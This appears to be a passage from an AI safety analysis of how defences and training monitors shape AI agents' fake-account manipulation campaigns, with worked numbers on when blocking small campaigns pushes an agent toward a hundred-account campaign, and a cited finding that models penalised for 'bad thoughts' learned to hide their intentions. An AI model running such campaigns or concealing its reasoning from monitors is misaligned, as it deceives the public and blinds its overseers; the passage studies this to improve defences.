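A defence that stops only small manipulation attempts increases the share of remaining attempts that are large campaigns, but not necessarily the number of large campaigns. Suppose 950 agents would each post one fake comment and 50 would each run a hundred accounts. Blocking the single comments raises the large campaigns' share from 5% to 100%, but there are still 50 of them. The defence does harm only if some of the 950 agents switch to large campaigns. If one in ten did, the number of large campaigns would nearly triple, to 145.

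Under the value formula, blocking small campaigns would push an agent to a large one only in some cases. With an S-shaped response, a loss of 50 at every size and no comparison between accounts, small campaigns are never the agent's best choice, so blocking them changes nothing. If a heavier penalty for large campaigns or a comparison of accounts has already cut the campaign to ten accounts, as in the examples above, a hundred accounts are worth less than doing nothing, so blocking the ten makes the agent give up. With a gradual response and a detection rate of 0.2% per account, ten accounts are worth 3.4 and a hundred are worth 0.2, so a defence that blocked only campaigns of one or ten accounts would push the agent to a hundred. This happens only at detection rates between about 0.14% and 0.2%. Below that range the agent prefers a hundred accounts even without the block, and above it the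 block makes the agent give up. Few defences would stop ten accounts and leave a hundred untouched, though a check for local knowledge might come close if the large campaign were in a city and the small one in a village.

Training is more worrying because it can select for large campaigns without any agent deciding to switch. Suppose that during training, 100 manipulation attempts succeed with one fake account each and 10 succeed with a hundred each. If the developer's monitor catches 90 of the small ones and one of the large ones, training rewards 10 small manipulations and 9 large ones. Large campaigns go from about a tenth of the successful manipulation to almost half of the rewarded manipulation. A monitor that compares accounts would have the opposite bias, so developers should test their monitors on simulated campaigns of several sizes before using them in training.

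Developers should also penalise the deception itself, without grading the reasoning they monitor. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. A developer that punished the permit agent for writing about fake residents could lose its best warning of a large campaign.
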